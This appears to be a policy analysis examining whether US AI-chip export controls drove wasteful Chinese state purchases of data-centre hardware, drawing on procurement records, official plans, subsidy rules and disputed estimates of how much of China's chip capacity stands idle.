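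In 2023 the six bodies encouraged data centres to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and promoted trials of key products, including GPUs. Two years later the State Council called for government funding and procurement to support AI. In the same paragraph it asked for better evaluation and risk management of state investment in the field, so it was not calling for purchases at any price. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that in November 2025 the authorities began to offer electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent to data centres that used domestic chips. Beijing's ban on foreign chips in state-funded centres is part of the same policy.

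The preference for domestic AI chips is the newest of the three goals and the easiest to connect to the controls, since foreign supply had become unreliable. But it mainly changes which chips are bought. A city that was going to build a centre anyway now fills it with Huawei's chips. Half-price electricity might cause some doubtful projects to go ahead, which would link the controls to overbuilding, but only from late 2025, after much of the building boom.

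### Testimony about urgency

Chan gave the most forceful account of a Chinese reaction when he appeared before the House Select Committee on China on 16 April 2026. He said two sets of US actions had "sent shockwaves through China's Party-state system" and led policymakers to prioritise self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The first set, under the first Trump administration, cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept the most advanced Dutch lithography machines out of China. The second was the controls of October 2022 and 2023. Chan did not say how much each set contributed to the shock.

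His written testimony links to many sources, but he gives none for the sentence about shockwaves. He follows it with market shares: domestic chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. These figures are poor evidence of what officials were thinking. Washington had banned the sale of Nvidia's best products to China, so the company's share would have dropped even if no one in Beijing had changed their mind.

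The rest of Chan's testimony fits poorly with the waste claim. He thinks Chinese policymakers are less interested in the race to artificial general intelligence than in efficient models, wide adoption and robots, partly because large-scale compute is hard to get. If the government is responding to a shortage of compute by learning to use less of it, buying hardware is not obviously its first concern. Patel, the chip analyst who thought sanctions had made China believe in semiconductors, likewise had not seen China come to believe in scale in the same way in 2024.

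Hao Chen, a research fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, made a similar claim in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, saying that the controls had created an acute "sense of urgency" in China. He cited "my other research", which he did not name, and the rise of domestic suppliers from under 10 per cent of the AI chip market to nearly 50 per cent in three years. This evidence is much the same as Chan's and has the same weakness. Chen also described urgency among competitors of American companies, who decided that they had to build their own technology, not among mayors or the heads of phone companies.

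Chen did describe the mechanism that critics of the controls need for their argument. Once a technology becomes a national campaign, he said, the state can mobilise resources on a scale that leads to "reckless investment and overcapacity". But he was talking about robotics, which he compared with solar panels and electric vehicles. If China's political system overbuilds solar panels without any chip controls, it can presumably do the same with data centres.

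Supporters of the controls reply that self-reliance was already policy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argued in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Xi's mandate for technological self-reliance predates the chip controls and "is not a response to U.S. policy". Dohmen (2025), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, traced the policy back to 2006 and said that the pursuit of technological leadership had intensified significantly under Xi. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that some of the causation ran the other way, since US officials tightened controls from 2018 partly out of concern about China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry.

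The dates support only the first half of the think tank's argument. A country can want its own chips for years and want them more after someone cuts off the supply, as CSIS's account of 2018 describes. The think tank's argument weakens the claim about computing centres more, because the building programme also predates the controls and neither Chan nor Chen offers evidence that officials gave it a new push in response to them.

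### Reading motives from official texts

The US controls may have mattered even though these plans do not mention them, because Chinese officials often refer to foreign pressure in stock phrases. CAICT (2022) mentions a "complex and grave international environment" in the same sentence as the pandemic, which could refer to American sanctions or to many other things. An explicit complaint about Washington would not prove that the controls mattered either, because a ministry that wants a larger budget has good reason to blame a foreign threat.

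Plans also cover so much that a mention in one is weak evidence of high priority. The draft five-year plan for 2026–2030 contains 109 major projects. The Work Report lists integrated circuits in the same sentence as biomedicine and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft). How often a document mentions computing power may mostly reflect what was fashionable when officials drafted it.

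Even numerical targets can be a poor guide. Officials like to set targets they expect to meet, and The Strategist gives a total of 268 EFLOPS for 2024, very close to the planned 260. More recent figures are hard to compare with the plan. In March 2026 a China Mobile executive put the country's 42 smart computing clusters at more than 1,590 EFLOPS, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). That is over five times the 2025 target for computing power of every kind. The most likely explanation is a change of units, since the same chip performs many more calculations per second on shorter numbers.

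New spending that came at the expense of something else would be more convincing evidence. The national data centre spending plan reported in 2026 could be such evidence if it adds to existing budgets instead of relabelling them. An order from SASAC with quantities and a deadline would be stronger evidence than a call for urgency, and stronger still if it cited the loss of American chips.

The best evidence would be a change in how the Party assesses officials and executives, because those assessments directly affect their careers. So far, the published criteria for central state-owned firms give critics of the controls little support, since none of the figures SASAC uses to grade the firms measures computing capacity. Strategic tasks and unpublished instructions could still matter a good deal. For local officials, a researcher could look for provinces that added computing power to their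 assessments after October 2022, and check whether they also added technologies that Washington had not restricted.

Xi's criticism of local leaders gives a hint of what such a comparison might find. The Strategist reports that he has rebuked them for all choosing the same projects and asked whether every province really had to develop "artificial intelligence, computing power, and new energy vehicles". Local governments rushed into electric cars too, even though the US chip controls did not cut off the supply of anything a province needs to build an ordinary one.

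## Which state buyers bought hardware, and why?

In 2024, state telecom operators and local governments planned or put out to tender at least 112 billion yuan (about $16 billion) of computing projects. Three of the largest private firms were on course to spend a combined 130 billion yuan, and their spending was growing much faster. The controls gave state buyers good reasons to buy early, speculate on shortages and choose Chinese chips. But they had much less to do with local officials' interest in visible growth, which is the motive most likely to lead to unwanted servers in small cities.

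### Purchases in 2024

The best breakdown of who bought what comes from the Chinese business magazine Caijing. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, summarised its figures in English:

| Buyers | Spending in 2024 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile and China Telecom | 84.5 billion yuan planned for computing (47.5 billion and 37 billion) | China Unicom, which published no figure |
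| Local governments and state-owned firms | At least 27.5 billion yuan in 30 or more tenders for AI computing centres, up to mid-October | Any project outside those tenders |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | More than 130 billion yuan of capital spending, projected from the first half of the year | ByteDance and Huawei, which are not listed companies |

These sums are not strictly comparable, because the private firms' capital spending covers land and other items as well as chips, and a tender is an offer to buy that may not lead to a purchase.

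The growth rates are more informative. The two operators planned to spend 13 per cent more on computing than in 2023, while the three private firms spent 121.6 per cent more in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. If a political campaign had been driving the market, state orders should have risen faster than private ones, but among the largest buyers, private orders rose faster. The operators may have made their big increase earlier, since they began moving money from 5G networks to computing in 2023. They may also have bought more AI servers and fewer ordinary ones within a similar budget. Caijing had no earlier total to compare for local governments, the buyers critics have most in mind.

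State buyers also bought different chips. China Mobile issued two tenders for more than 9,200 servers in total with Huawei's Ascend chips. At four to eight chips per server, that is 37,000 to 74,000 chips, or 12 to 25 per cent of the 300,000 Huawei chips that Caijing thought China had added that year. Some Chinese articles put the domestic share of China Mobile's new computing infrastructure at 85 per cent. Che writes in *China sees glut of AI data centres* that one of China Mobile's centres, in the north-eastern city of Harbin, runs on 18,000 domestic chips.

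Caijing estimated that China added 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips in the same year, and assumed that the big technology firms relied largely on Nvidia. If so, China Mobile's orders took few Nvidia chips from other buyers. The orders may have taken Ascend chips from private buyers, but many developers still preferred to avoid Ascend chips in 2024.

### Spending since 2024

The Chinese state funded AI data centres before the controls and has continued to do so since. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reports, based on a review of government tenders, that such projects have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. That averages over $20 billion a year, somewhat more than the 2024 figures for the operators and local governments combined.

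China's intelligent computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). That total includes private data centres, so it does not measure how much the state bought.

The largest reported figure is $295 billion. On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC (the state planning agency) and other bodies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Unnamed people familiar with the plan said China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the centres, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. The total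 would exclude spending by private firms such as Alibaba. The same people said the plan was at an early stage and could change.

The next day, Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the number to a January 2025 press conference where officials launched guidelines for a national data infrastructure. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reported the forecast as about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, reported that Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, attributed the forecast to a preliminary industry estimate. So the 2 trillion yuan started as a rough forecast of total investment by all parties in data infrastructure, a broader category than data centres.

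Trivium is probably right about where the $295 billion figure came from, but Bloomberg also reported that state operators would run most of the centres and that 80 per cent of the technology would be domestic. Nobody appears to have announced either detail in January 2025. Officials may have attached a more specific plan to an existing total. Either way, the figure is not a record of purchases or good evidence of a sudden rise in state spending in 2026.

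A newer official forecast is twice as large. On 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang said that enterprises would provide most of the money, but the state's share is unclear because enterprises include state-owned companies such as China Mobile. The programme also covers water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Xinhua gave its purpose as expanding domestic demand and stabilising growth, which China would have wanted in 2026 with or without US chip controls.

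Private demand remains very large by comparison. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* cited reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 3 million of a workstation chip that Nvidia is still allowed to sell to China. Only about a tenth of the orders could be met, but the firms were trying to spend more than half of what the 2 trillion yuan plan would provide in an average year on a single product.

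### A test for non-market purchases

To tell whether a purchase is non-market, one can divide what the buyer hopes to gain into five parts:

- R, income from customers or from reselling the hardware, leaving out any part that the state pays
- U, the value of the buyer's own use
- I, the value of having the hardware if supply is cut off
- S, subsidies, permits and any rescue that the buyer expects if the project fails
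- P, political benefits, such as promotion or the approval of superiors

The buyer goes ahead when R + U + I + S + P is greater than C, the full cost of buying and running the hardware. The purchase is non-market if R + U + I alone is less than C, because the buyer then needed the subsidy or the political benefit to justify it.

Whether a purchase counts as non-market depends on what the buyer expected at the time, so a city that bought servers to please the provincial governor made a non-market purchase even if an AI boom later used all their capacity.

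Nobody publishes these values, so researchers have to infer them from feasibility studies, signed customers and contract terms. For example, the tender for a project worth about 200 million yuan in Dezhou, Shandong province, required the contractor to operate the centre for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from computing each year. Bidders would accept those terms only if they expected customers, or expected the city not to enforce the terms.

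The five motives that Chinese and Western accounts mention most often fare differently under the test:

| Motive | Market purchase? | Could the controls have strengthened the motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Political instruction | No, if the buyer had too little use for the hardware | Yes for the choice of domestic chips, with little evidence for the amount bought |
| Careers and local growth targets | No | Very little |
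| Subsidies and permits | No, if the support decided the matter | Yes, where the support favours domestic chips |
| Fear of a cut-off | Yes, if the buyer expects to need the hardware | Yes, directly |
| Speculation on scarcity | Usually, if the buyer's own money is at risk | Yes, on top of a worldwide shortage |

### Political instruction

SASAC's February 2024 instruction to build intelligent computing centres faster gave the heads of the telecom operators a political reason to buy, but they also had a commercial reason in their cloud businesses. Their purchases fail the test only if the commercial reason was not enough by itself, and the published plans do not show whether it was. A company expanding a promising business could easily have planned an increase of 13 per cent.

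The instructions that journalists have uncovered are mostly about which chips to buy. Che reported in 2024 that many government-backed projects had received tacit orders to favour domestic processors and memory over foreign ones. A former manager at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, told Che that government-built centres often had to use domestic hardware and software together. The manager said domestic chips worked with only certain models, so a company that wanted to train or use foreign models had to find Nvidia chips elsewhere.

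An order to use a particular brand of chip can turn a market purchase into a non-market one. Suppose a city plans a centre with Nvidia chips, expecting local companies to rent it, and then learns that it must install Ascend chips. Some of those companies will no longer want to rent, so the expected revenue falls. If the city builds anyway, its reasons may be political. The controls plausibly contributed to such orders by making foreign supply unreliable, though officials had favoured domestic technology long before 2022.

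Orders to replace working hardware are the clearest case of non-market buying. CSIS cites a report that the industry ministry told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign semiconductors from their networks by 2027. An operator that replaces a working processor with one that does the same job gains little revenue from the purchase. But the order covered telecom networks, where most processors are not AI chips.

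A broader instruction followed in autumn 2025, and later accounts have described it in different ways. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said that Beijing had ordered all state-funded data centres to stop using or buying foreign AI chips, and called the order "new legislation". The original Reuters report, which relied on two unnamed sources, described something narrower and less certain:

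- The government had issued guidance that new data centre projects with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips.
- Regulators had told projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.
- Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.
- The guidance covered Nvidia's H20, and also the B200 and H200, which Chinese buyers could then get only on the grey market.
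- The sources did not identify the regulators, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

Reuters did not report any requirement for finished centres to remove their chips. The guidance applied more widely than "state-funded" might suggest, since most Chinese data centres have received some state support for their construction. One project that stopped because of the guidance belonged to a private technology company in a north-western province.

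The guidance could have increased buying in some cases and reduced it in others. A half-equipped centre that removed its Nvidia chips had to buy Chinese replacements, but the north-western project never broke ground. The guidance came out in late 2025, so it cannot explain hardware that state buyers ordered in 2023 or 2024.

Beijing has also tried to influence purchases outside state-funded centres. In May 2026, nine types of domestic AI chip passed a government security review, which Bloomberg said made wider use possible in sectors with stricter security requirements. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that officials had considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of domestic chips with every order for Nvidia's H200.

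### Careers and local growth

A new data centre adds to a city's recorded investment during construction, whether or not anyone later rents it, and gives officials a building to show visitors from the capital. An anonymous employee of a Chinese AI chip start-up told Che that provincial governments were rushing to support data centres to stimulate their economies, with little thought for how the centres would operate. Wang Wei, chief technology officer of the cloud software company ZStack, said in 2024 that governments had started to look for competent operators, whereas previously it had been enough to build the centre.

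If these accounts are right, many local purchases from 2023 and early 2024 fail the test, because a buyer who has not considered how a centre will operate can hardly have a serious forecast of its revenue. But both speakers work for companies that sell to data centres, and neither gave a number.

Some local governments planned very large projects. In May 2024 Jixi, a coal-mining city near the Russian border, signed a deal with a construction company from Hainan, an island at the other end of the country, for a 14-billion-yuan data centre using only Chinese suppliers. That is about half of what Caijing counted in local tenders nationwide. Announced investments often exceed actual spending, and Caijing called its own count very incomplete, so the total from press releases would be a poor measure of the boom.

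The controls had little effect on these incentives, but they may have helped suppliers sell to local officials. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a research body under the NDRC, warned that many places were building data centres to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand. With Nvidia's best chips barred, Huawei and its dealers had fewer competitors for these sales. An industry expert quoted by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost said Huawei had put significant resources into computing centres before users were ready for domestic chips. The controls could plausibly have led to unnecessary purchases in this way, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

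### Subsidies and permits

Large data centres need government approval for the energy they will use, so officials can control how many are built and what they contain. According to TMTPost, the NDRC had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres by late 2024, though it could make an exception for a centre that used Huawei chips and was in one of the eight hubs of the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme.

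The rule gives developers who want to build a strong reason to choose Huawei, but it also stops many others from building at all. Critics of the controls can fairly cite it as a case of Beijing favouring domestic chips. It is weak evidence that Beijing wanted state buyers to purchase as much hardware as possible, because the commission was trying to slow construction.

Compute vouchers subsidise customers rather than the owners of the hardware, and several cities pay a higher rate if the chips are domestic. Sun reports that Hangzhou refunds 30 per cent for domestic computing and 20 per cent for other kinds, and also lists the 40 and 30 per cent refunds in Beijing's Yizhuang development zone among firms' incentives.

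After refunds, a company in Yizhuang pays 60 yuan for every 100 yuan of domestic computing and 70 yuan for every 100 yuan of foreign computing. Domestic computing is therefore cheaper if its list price for the same work is less than about 17 per cent above the foreign price (70 divided by 60 is 1.17). In Hangzhou the margin is about 14 per cent. A difference of this size can change a close decision, but a company whose work takes twice as long on an Ascend chip will not switch because of it.

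The voucher budgets are also small. Yizhuang offers 100 million yuan of vouchers a year, enough to refund 40 per cent of 250 million yuan in computing bills. Hangzhou's 250 million could support about 830 million yuan of domestic computing. Shenzhen's first batch, in March 2025, gave nearly 200 million yuan to about 40 firms. Together, these sums are a few per cent of the 27.5 billion yuan in Caijing's list of tenders. The budgets could grow, since eight ministries mentioned compute vouchers in a January 2026 joint guideline on AI in manufacturing.

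Vouchers can reduce waste by bringing customers to an existing centre, but they can also add to it if a city counts on voucher-funded demand when it decides to build. The test excludes that demand from revenue because the city would be paying its own customers. The export controls more plausibly encouraged the higher voucher rate for domestic chips than the vouchers themselves, which resemble subsidies that Chinese cities have offered in other industries for years.

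### Fear of a cut-off

The controls had their most direct effect on buyers who feared losing their supply. From October 2022 to April 2025, Washington cut off the best Nvidia chip then on sale in China three times. In September 2024 a Huawei representative told Caijing that H20s were still arriving but supply could stop at any moment, so it was necessary to prepare for the worst. Huawei had an obvious interest in saying so, but Washington did cut off the H20 seven months later.

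A simple calculation shows when buying early makes sense. Suppose a company will need a chip next year and can buy it today at the normal price. Holding it for a year costs a fraction h of the price, counting interest, storage and the chip's loss of value. There is a probability q that supply stops before next year, in which case the company will have to pay m times the normal price on the grey market. Buying early is then cheaper on average if

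q × (m − 1) > h

A strategic planner at a leading Chinese technology firm said that in 2023 the firm had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official price for A100s, H100s and their modified versions. If holding a chip costs 20 per cent of its official price, buying early saves money on average when the chance of a cut-off is above 40 per cent, assuming the price would then rise to 1.5 times the official one, or above 20 per cent if it would double. Given three cut-offs in thirty months, a careful finance director could well have put the chance that high.

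Buying chips early as insurance against the next cut-off makes sense only for a buyer that expects to need them, such as a telecom operator with a growing cloud business. A city with no customers for computing has no such reason to buy, no matter how likely another cut-off is.

CSIS applies the same reasoning to the choice of supplier. For decades, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. In about 2015 it set a target for Chinese firms to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached only about 30 per cent. According to CSIS, the controls aligned customers' demand with Chinese suppliers' products and plans, because customers now risked losing access to high-end foreign chips altogether or having to rely on smuggling.

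If CSIS is right, a state operator that buys Ascend chips may be paying more for less performance to get a supplier that Washington cannot directly cut off. It also gains experience with hardware it expects to depend on. A company outside China might pay extra for a second supplier for the same reason, and people wouldn't normally call that waste. On that account, much of the switch to domestic chips makes the controls look counterproductive because the money is well spent.

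Precautionary purchases are hard to distinguish from those made on government orders. CSIS gives three reasons why Chinese companies have switched to domestic versions of older types of chip: they wanted protection from future controls, the government told them to, and the domestic chips had improved. Its figures for rising market share are consistent with any mixture of the three. A telecom executive who has read SASAC's instructions and also worries about supply may not know which mattered more.

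### Speculation on scarcity

Some buyers wanted chips mainly because they expected the chips to rise in value. TMTPost quoted a technical expert who said many buyers came from outside the industry, thought they could make money by hoarding chips, and "stuffed them into a random data center". In 2023, companies and local governments assumed that owning AI chips would be enough to make a profit.

The controls encouraged this by making Nvidia chips scarcer in China than elsewhere, and each new rule gave owners of existing stock a reason to expect higher prices. But Nvidia's chips were scarce almost everywhere in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to train large models. According to ChinaTalk, that surge in demand caused the Chinese shortage, and the controls and panic buying made it worse.

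A speculative purchase usually passes the market test, because the buyer expects revenue. It can still be wasteful, since a speculator may not know how to connect a thousand chips or keep them running. Badly used hardware is therefore not enough to show that politics motivated the purchase, and the controls may have caused some waste without any non-market buying.

The manager of a city-owned company who counts on a rescue may take a gamble that no private investor would accept. Such a purchase fails the test, because the manager would not have made it without expecting a rescue. In that case the controls created the opportunity to speculate, and China's financial system removed the fear of loss that would have restrained the buyer. It is hard to say how much of the loss each caused.

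### State bodies that still ask for Nvidia chips

Other state buyers want a particular American chip for a particular job, according to procurement records. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed AI chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). Many of the chips were part of larger orders for assorted equipment, and regional resellers not authorised by Nvidia often supplied them.

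One buyer was CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, whose white papers warned of a "chokepoint" in computing equipment. It awarded a contract for four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely, but its tender did not yet have a winner.

In a fuller report that September, C4ADS (2026) said its findings almost certainly understated the number of chips reaching China. The findings cover about half a year and include only chips named in the documents. For a 2024 New York Times investigation, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022.

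The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, also publishes some of its procurement requests. For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents. They found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, some for restricted chips and some for chips that were still legal to sell. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research that included modelling infrared signatures. In July 2024, a unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide V100 or A100 chips.

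Many of the same documents required domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their sample how widely the PLA uses American chips. An earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), used PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 to examine the military's goals for command, surveillance and targeting systems.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, reports a larger count in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 named a specific chip. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These numbers do not fully support the headline, because, as The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* points out, it is unclear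 from the records whether restricted chips reached the military. Some of the A100 records may also date from before October 2022, and the 70 A800 records come from the year or so when that chip was legal to sell. WireScreen also found that the controls had caused failed tenders and shortages among suppliers.

The stated purpose is the most useful detail in these records for judging whether the purchases were wasteful. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit seeking A100-class servers specified that they must run a well-known password-cracking program. Buyers like this have a use for the hardware, which satisfies the market test even though the user is an army. They are also unlikely to leave many chips idle if they order only sixteen at a time.

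But procurement records cover very little of the trade. C4ADS found 56 chips, whereas Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. These studies don't show whether state buyers hold a large share of the smuggled hardware or almost none of it.

AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) carried a Reuters review in November that described larger state-backed projects. Using more than 150 tenders, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, Reuters identified over 23 billion yuan of projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The developers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. The total includes buildings and power systems, and covers both finished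 installations and plans.

A year after the guidance on state-funded centres, some local governments were still backing projects with Nvidia chips. The projects may have been too far along to stop, or in provinces where the guidance did not apply. The developers may also have ignored the guidance because they thought customers would pay more for Nvidia chips. A buyer who only wanted to please Beijing would have chosen Huawei. One site in Gansu, a poor north-western province, was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they arrived.

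## How much of the hardware was wasted?

China's AI data centres seem to have used only about a third of their available chip time in 2024 and 2025. That rate is poor, but not far from normal for government clouds. The underlying figures probably leave out most of China's AI chips. Much of the idle hardware was in small local centres, while by 2026 the large cloud companies could not get enough hardware. The popular claim that 80 per cent of Chinese computing capacity is idle began as an upper estimate for new capacity alone.

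### What a utilisation rate measures

A utilisation rate is the share of available capacity in use over a period, but people in the industry calculate it in several ways. A commentary on a Chinese news site, Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), lists five. The measures that matter most here give very different results:

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | Racks with equipment in them, out of all racks | Under 60 per cent across the Chinese industry in 2024 |
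| Chip-hours sold | Hours that customers pay for, out of all hours on offer | Possibly what China's national figures measure |
| Time allocated | Hours that software assigns to jobs, out of all hours | 93 per cent in a large Alibaba cluster |
| Processor activity | Processing units at work while a job holds the chip | 6 per cent for a typical online task in the same cluster |
| Useful arithmetic | Calculations a model needs, out of the chip's theoretical maximum | 40 to 50 per cent in a good training cluster |

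Guancha describes a centre in western China, designed for about 1,000 chips, that had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30 per cent of its installed servers, so it was using under 15 per cent of its planned capacity. But the empty racks wasted floor space, cooling and power connections, and did not deprive AI developers of any chips.

Allocated time, by contrast, can make a cluster look busier than it is. The University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a statistics page for one of the university's clusters, reports that software assigned 77.7 per cent of available chip-hours to jobs. The page warns that the software cannot detect whether an assigned chip was doing anything.

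*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records covering 155,410 chips shared by 81 Alibaba departments. Jobs held 93 per cent of the chips, but the median online inference task kept only 6 per cent of a chip's processing units busy. Departments reserve spare chips for busy hours and breakdowns, and a language model can fill a chip's memory while leaving most of its arithmetic units idle. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly any card in its cloud servers was idle, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). He could have been right about allocation even if much of the chips' arithmetic capacity went unused.

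Measuring useful arithmetic comes closest to measuring effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the share of their capacity that does useful work. But it also makes every data centre look underused. CAICT considers 40 to 50 per cent a good result for a training cluster, so a well-run cluster that never stopped would still seem half idle.

### The 32 per cent estimate

TMTPost made the most specific early estimate, which ChinaTalk relayed in English. TMTPost reported that intelligent computing centres supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024, of which 560 million were used. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. These figures give a utilisation rate of 32.9 per cent, which TMTPost reported as 32 per cent.

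That half-year had 4,368 hours, so 1.7 billion card-hours equals about 390,000 chips available around the clock. Around 128,000 of them were in use and 261,000 were not.

No data centre sells every hour, so not all the idle chips were wasted. The same article gave 40 to 60 per cent as a reasonable rate for public clouds, which rent to anyone, and 25 to 40 per cent for government clouds. It put the rate for privately run computing at no more than 5 per cent. At public cloud rates, the centres would have used between 680 million and 1.02 billion card-hours. The shortfall equals 27,000 to 105,000 chips running full time, far fewer than 261,000. At government cloud rates, there was no shortfall.

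These benchmarks are weak, however. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were urging government departments to move computing onto cloud services at the time, and a high utilisation rate for public clouds helped their case. Deloitte (2024) gave similar rates, about 40 per cent for public clouds and at most 5 per cent for private ones, in a report produced with Alibaba. The 5 per cent figure probably does not describe AI chips. Che attributes a rate of under 5 per cent to the State Information Centre, and that rate is for the central processors in privately held servers. An office server may do little at night, so its utilisation does not show how heavily a company uses its H100s.

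In 2025, CAICT counted 3.8 billion card-hours supplied and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8 per cent. If the 2024 and 2025 estimates cover the same kinds of centre, use grew by about 25 per cent from its 2024 pace and supply by about 12 per cent. The unused hours were still equivalent to about 274,000 chips sitting idle all year, slightly more than before.

Coverage is a bigger problem for the 2025 figure. Its 3.8 billion card-hours equal only 434,000 chips running all year. The supplier counts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* add up to around 4.4 million chips bought legally from abroad or made in China, excluding smuggled ones. Some of those arrived during 2025 or later, but CAICT's total must still leave out most of the rest. The most likely omission is the chips owned by private technology firms, which have strong reasons to keep them in use.

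### Where 20–30 per cent and 80 per cent came from

A Reuters report that Malay Mail (2025) carried in July 2025 made the range of 20 to 30 per cent widely known. Four unnamed sources put utilisation at about that level after a three-year building boom. The report was mainly about centres backed by local governments and did not define utilisation.

Other estimates are similar. The AI research institute of Inspur, a server maker, put average utilisation at intelligent computing centres at about 30 per cent. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud put it slightly lower. He said the chips are on average only half loaded and run at 60 per cent of their rated speed, which gives 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.6).

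Huxiu concluded that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power went on idle capacity, and treated similar estimates from Inspur, Tencent and CAICT as confirmation. But by Zhang's numbers the chips were half loaded, and some of the remaining loss would occur in any data centre. CAICT seems to have measured the share of chip time in use, which is a different quantity. The estimates may agree partly by coincidence, or because people in the industry repeat one another. They make it very likely that use was low, but don't establish how low.

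The 80 per cent figure is less well sourced. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The same article cited a count by KZ Consulting, a market research firm, of more than 500 data centre projects. Tom's Hardware noted in its summary that only about 150 were reportedly operating by late 2024. Most of the projects were therefore still planned or under construction and contained no idle chips.

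Later reports dropped the qualifications. Wccftech wrote that more than 80 per cent of China's AI computing resources were idle, although the original figure was an upper limit and covered only new capacity. By mid-2026 the bank JPMorgan was citing data that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle. Guancha objected that the category of data centres includes ordinary web hosting, cloud computing and supercomputers as well as AI centres.

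Huxiu's September 2026 article made a similar unsupported inference when it said that more than half of China's 500-odd intelligent computing centres were vacant. It relied on the average utilisation rates of 30 and 36.8 per cent, but an average of 30 per cent could equally come from every centre running at 30 per cent.

In November 2025 CAICT, a think tank under the ministry that promoted the building programme, wrote that use varied widely and was a particular concern at centres led by local governments or state-owned companies. It gave no figure, but this is the most credible admission of a problem because CAICT had little reason to exaggerate it.

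### Why chips stood idle

Many owners had enough chips for a large job but could not use them together. An Lin, who directs a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, divided China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters into three kinds:

- In a fake cluster, one company owns 10,000 chips but keeps them in several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.
- In a pseudo cluster, all 10,000 chips are in one data centre, but they never work on a single large model. Some might train one model while the rest train another.
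- In a true cluster, all 10,000 chips can train one model together.

A pseudo cluster can be fully in use. If its customers want to run only small jobs, the only waste is any money spent preparing for larger ones. A fake cluster, like any scattered group of chips, is useful mainly for inference and smaller training jobs.

Even a skilled operator struggles to keep chips usable in large groups. Li and colleagues tested how many 128-chip jobs Alibaba's cluster could accept. It could accept 32 on Nvidia's H20 chips, but only 17 if each job had to stay behind a single network switch, where chips exchanged data 27 per cent faster. On the older A100 chips, the number fell from eight to zero under the same restriction.

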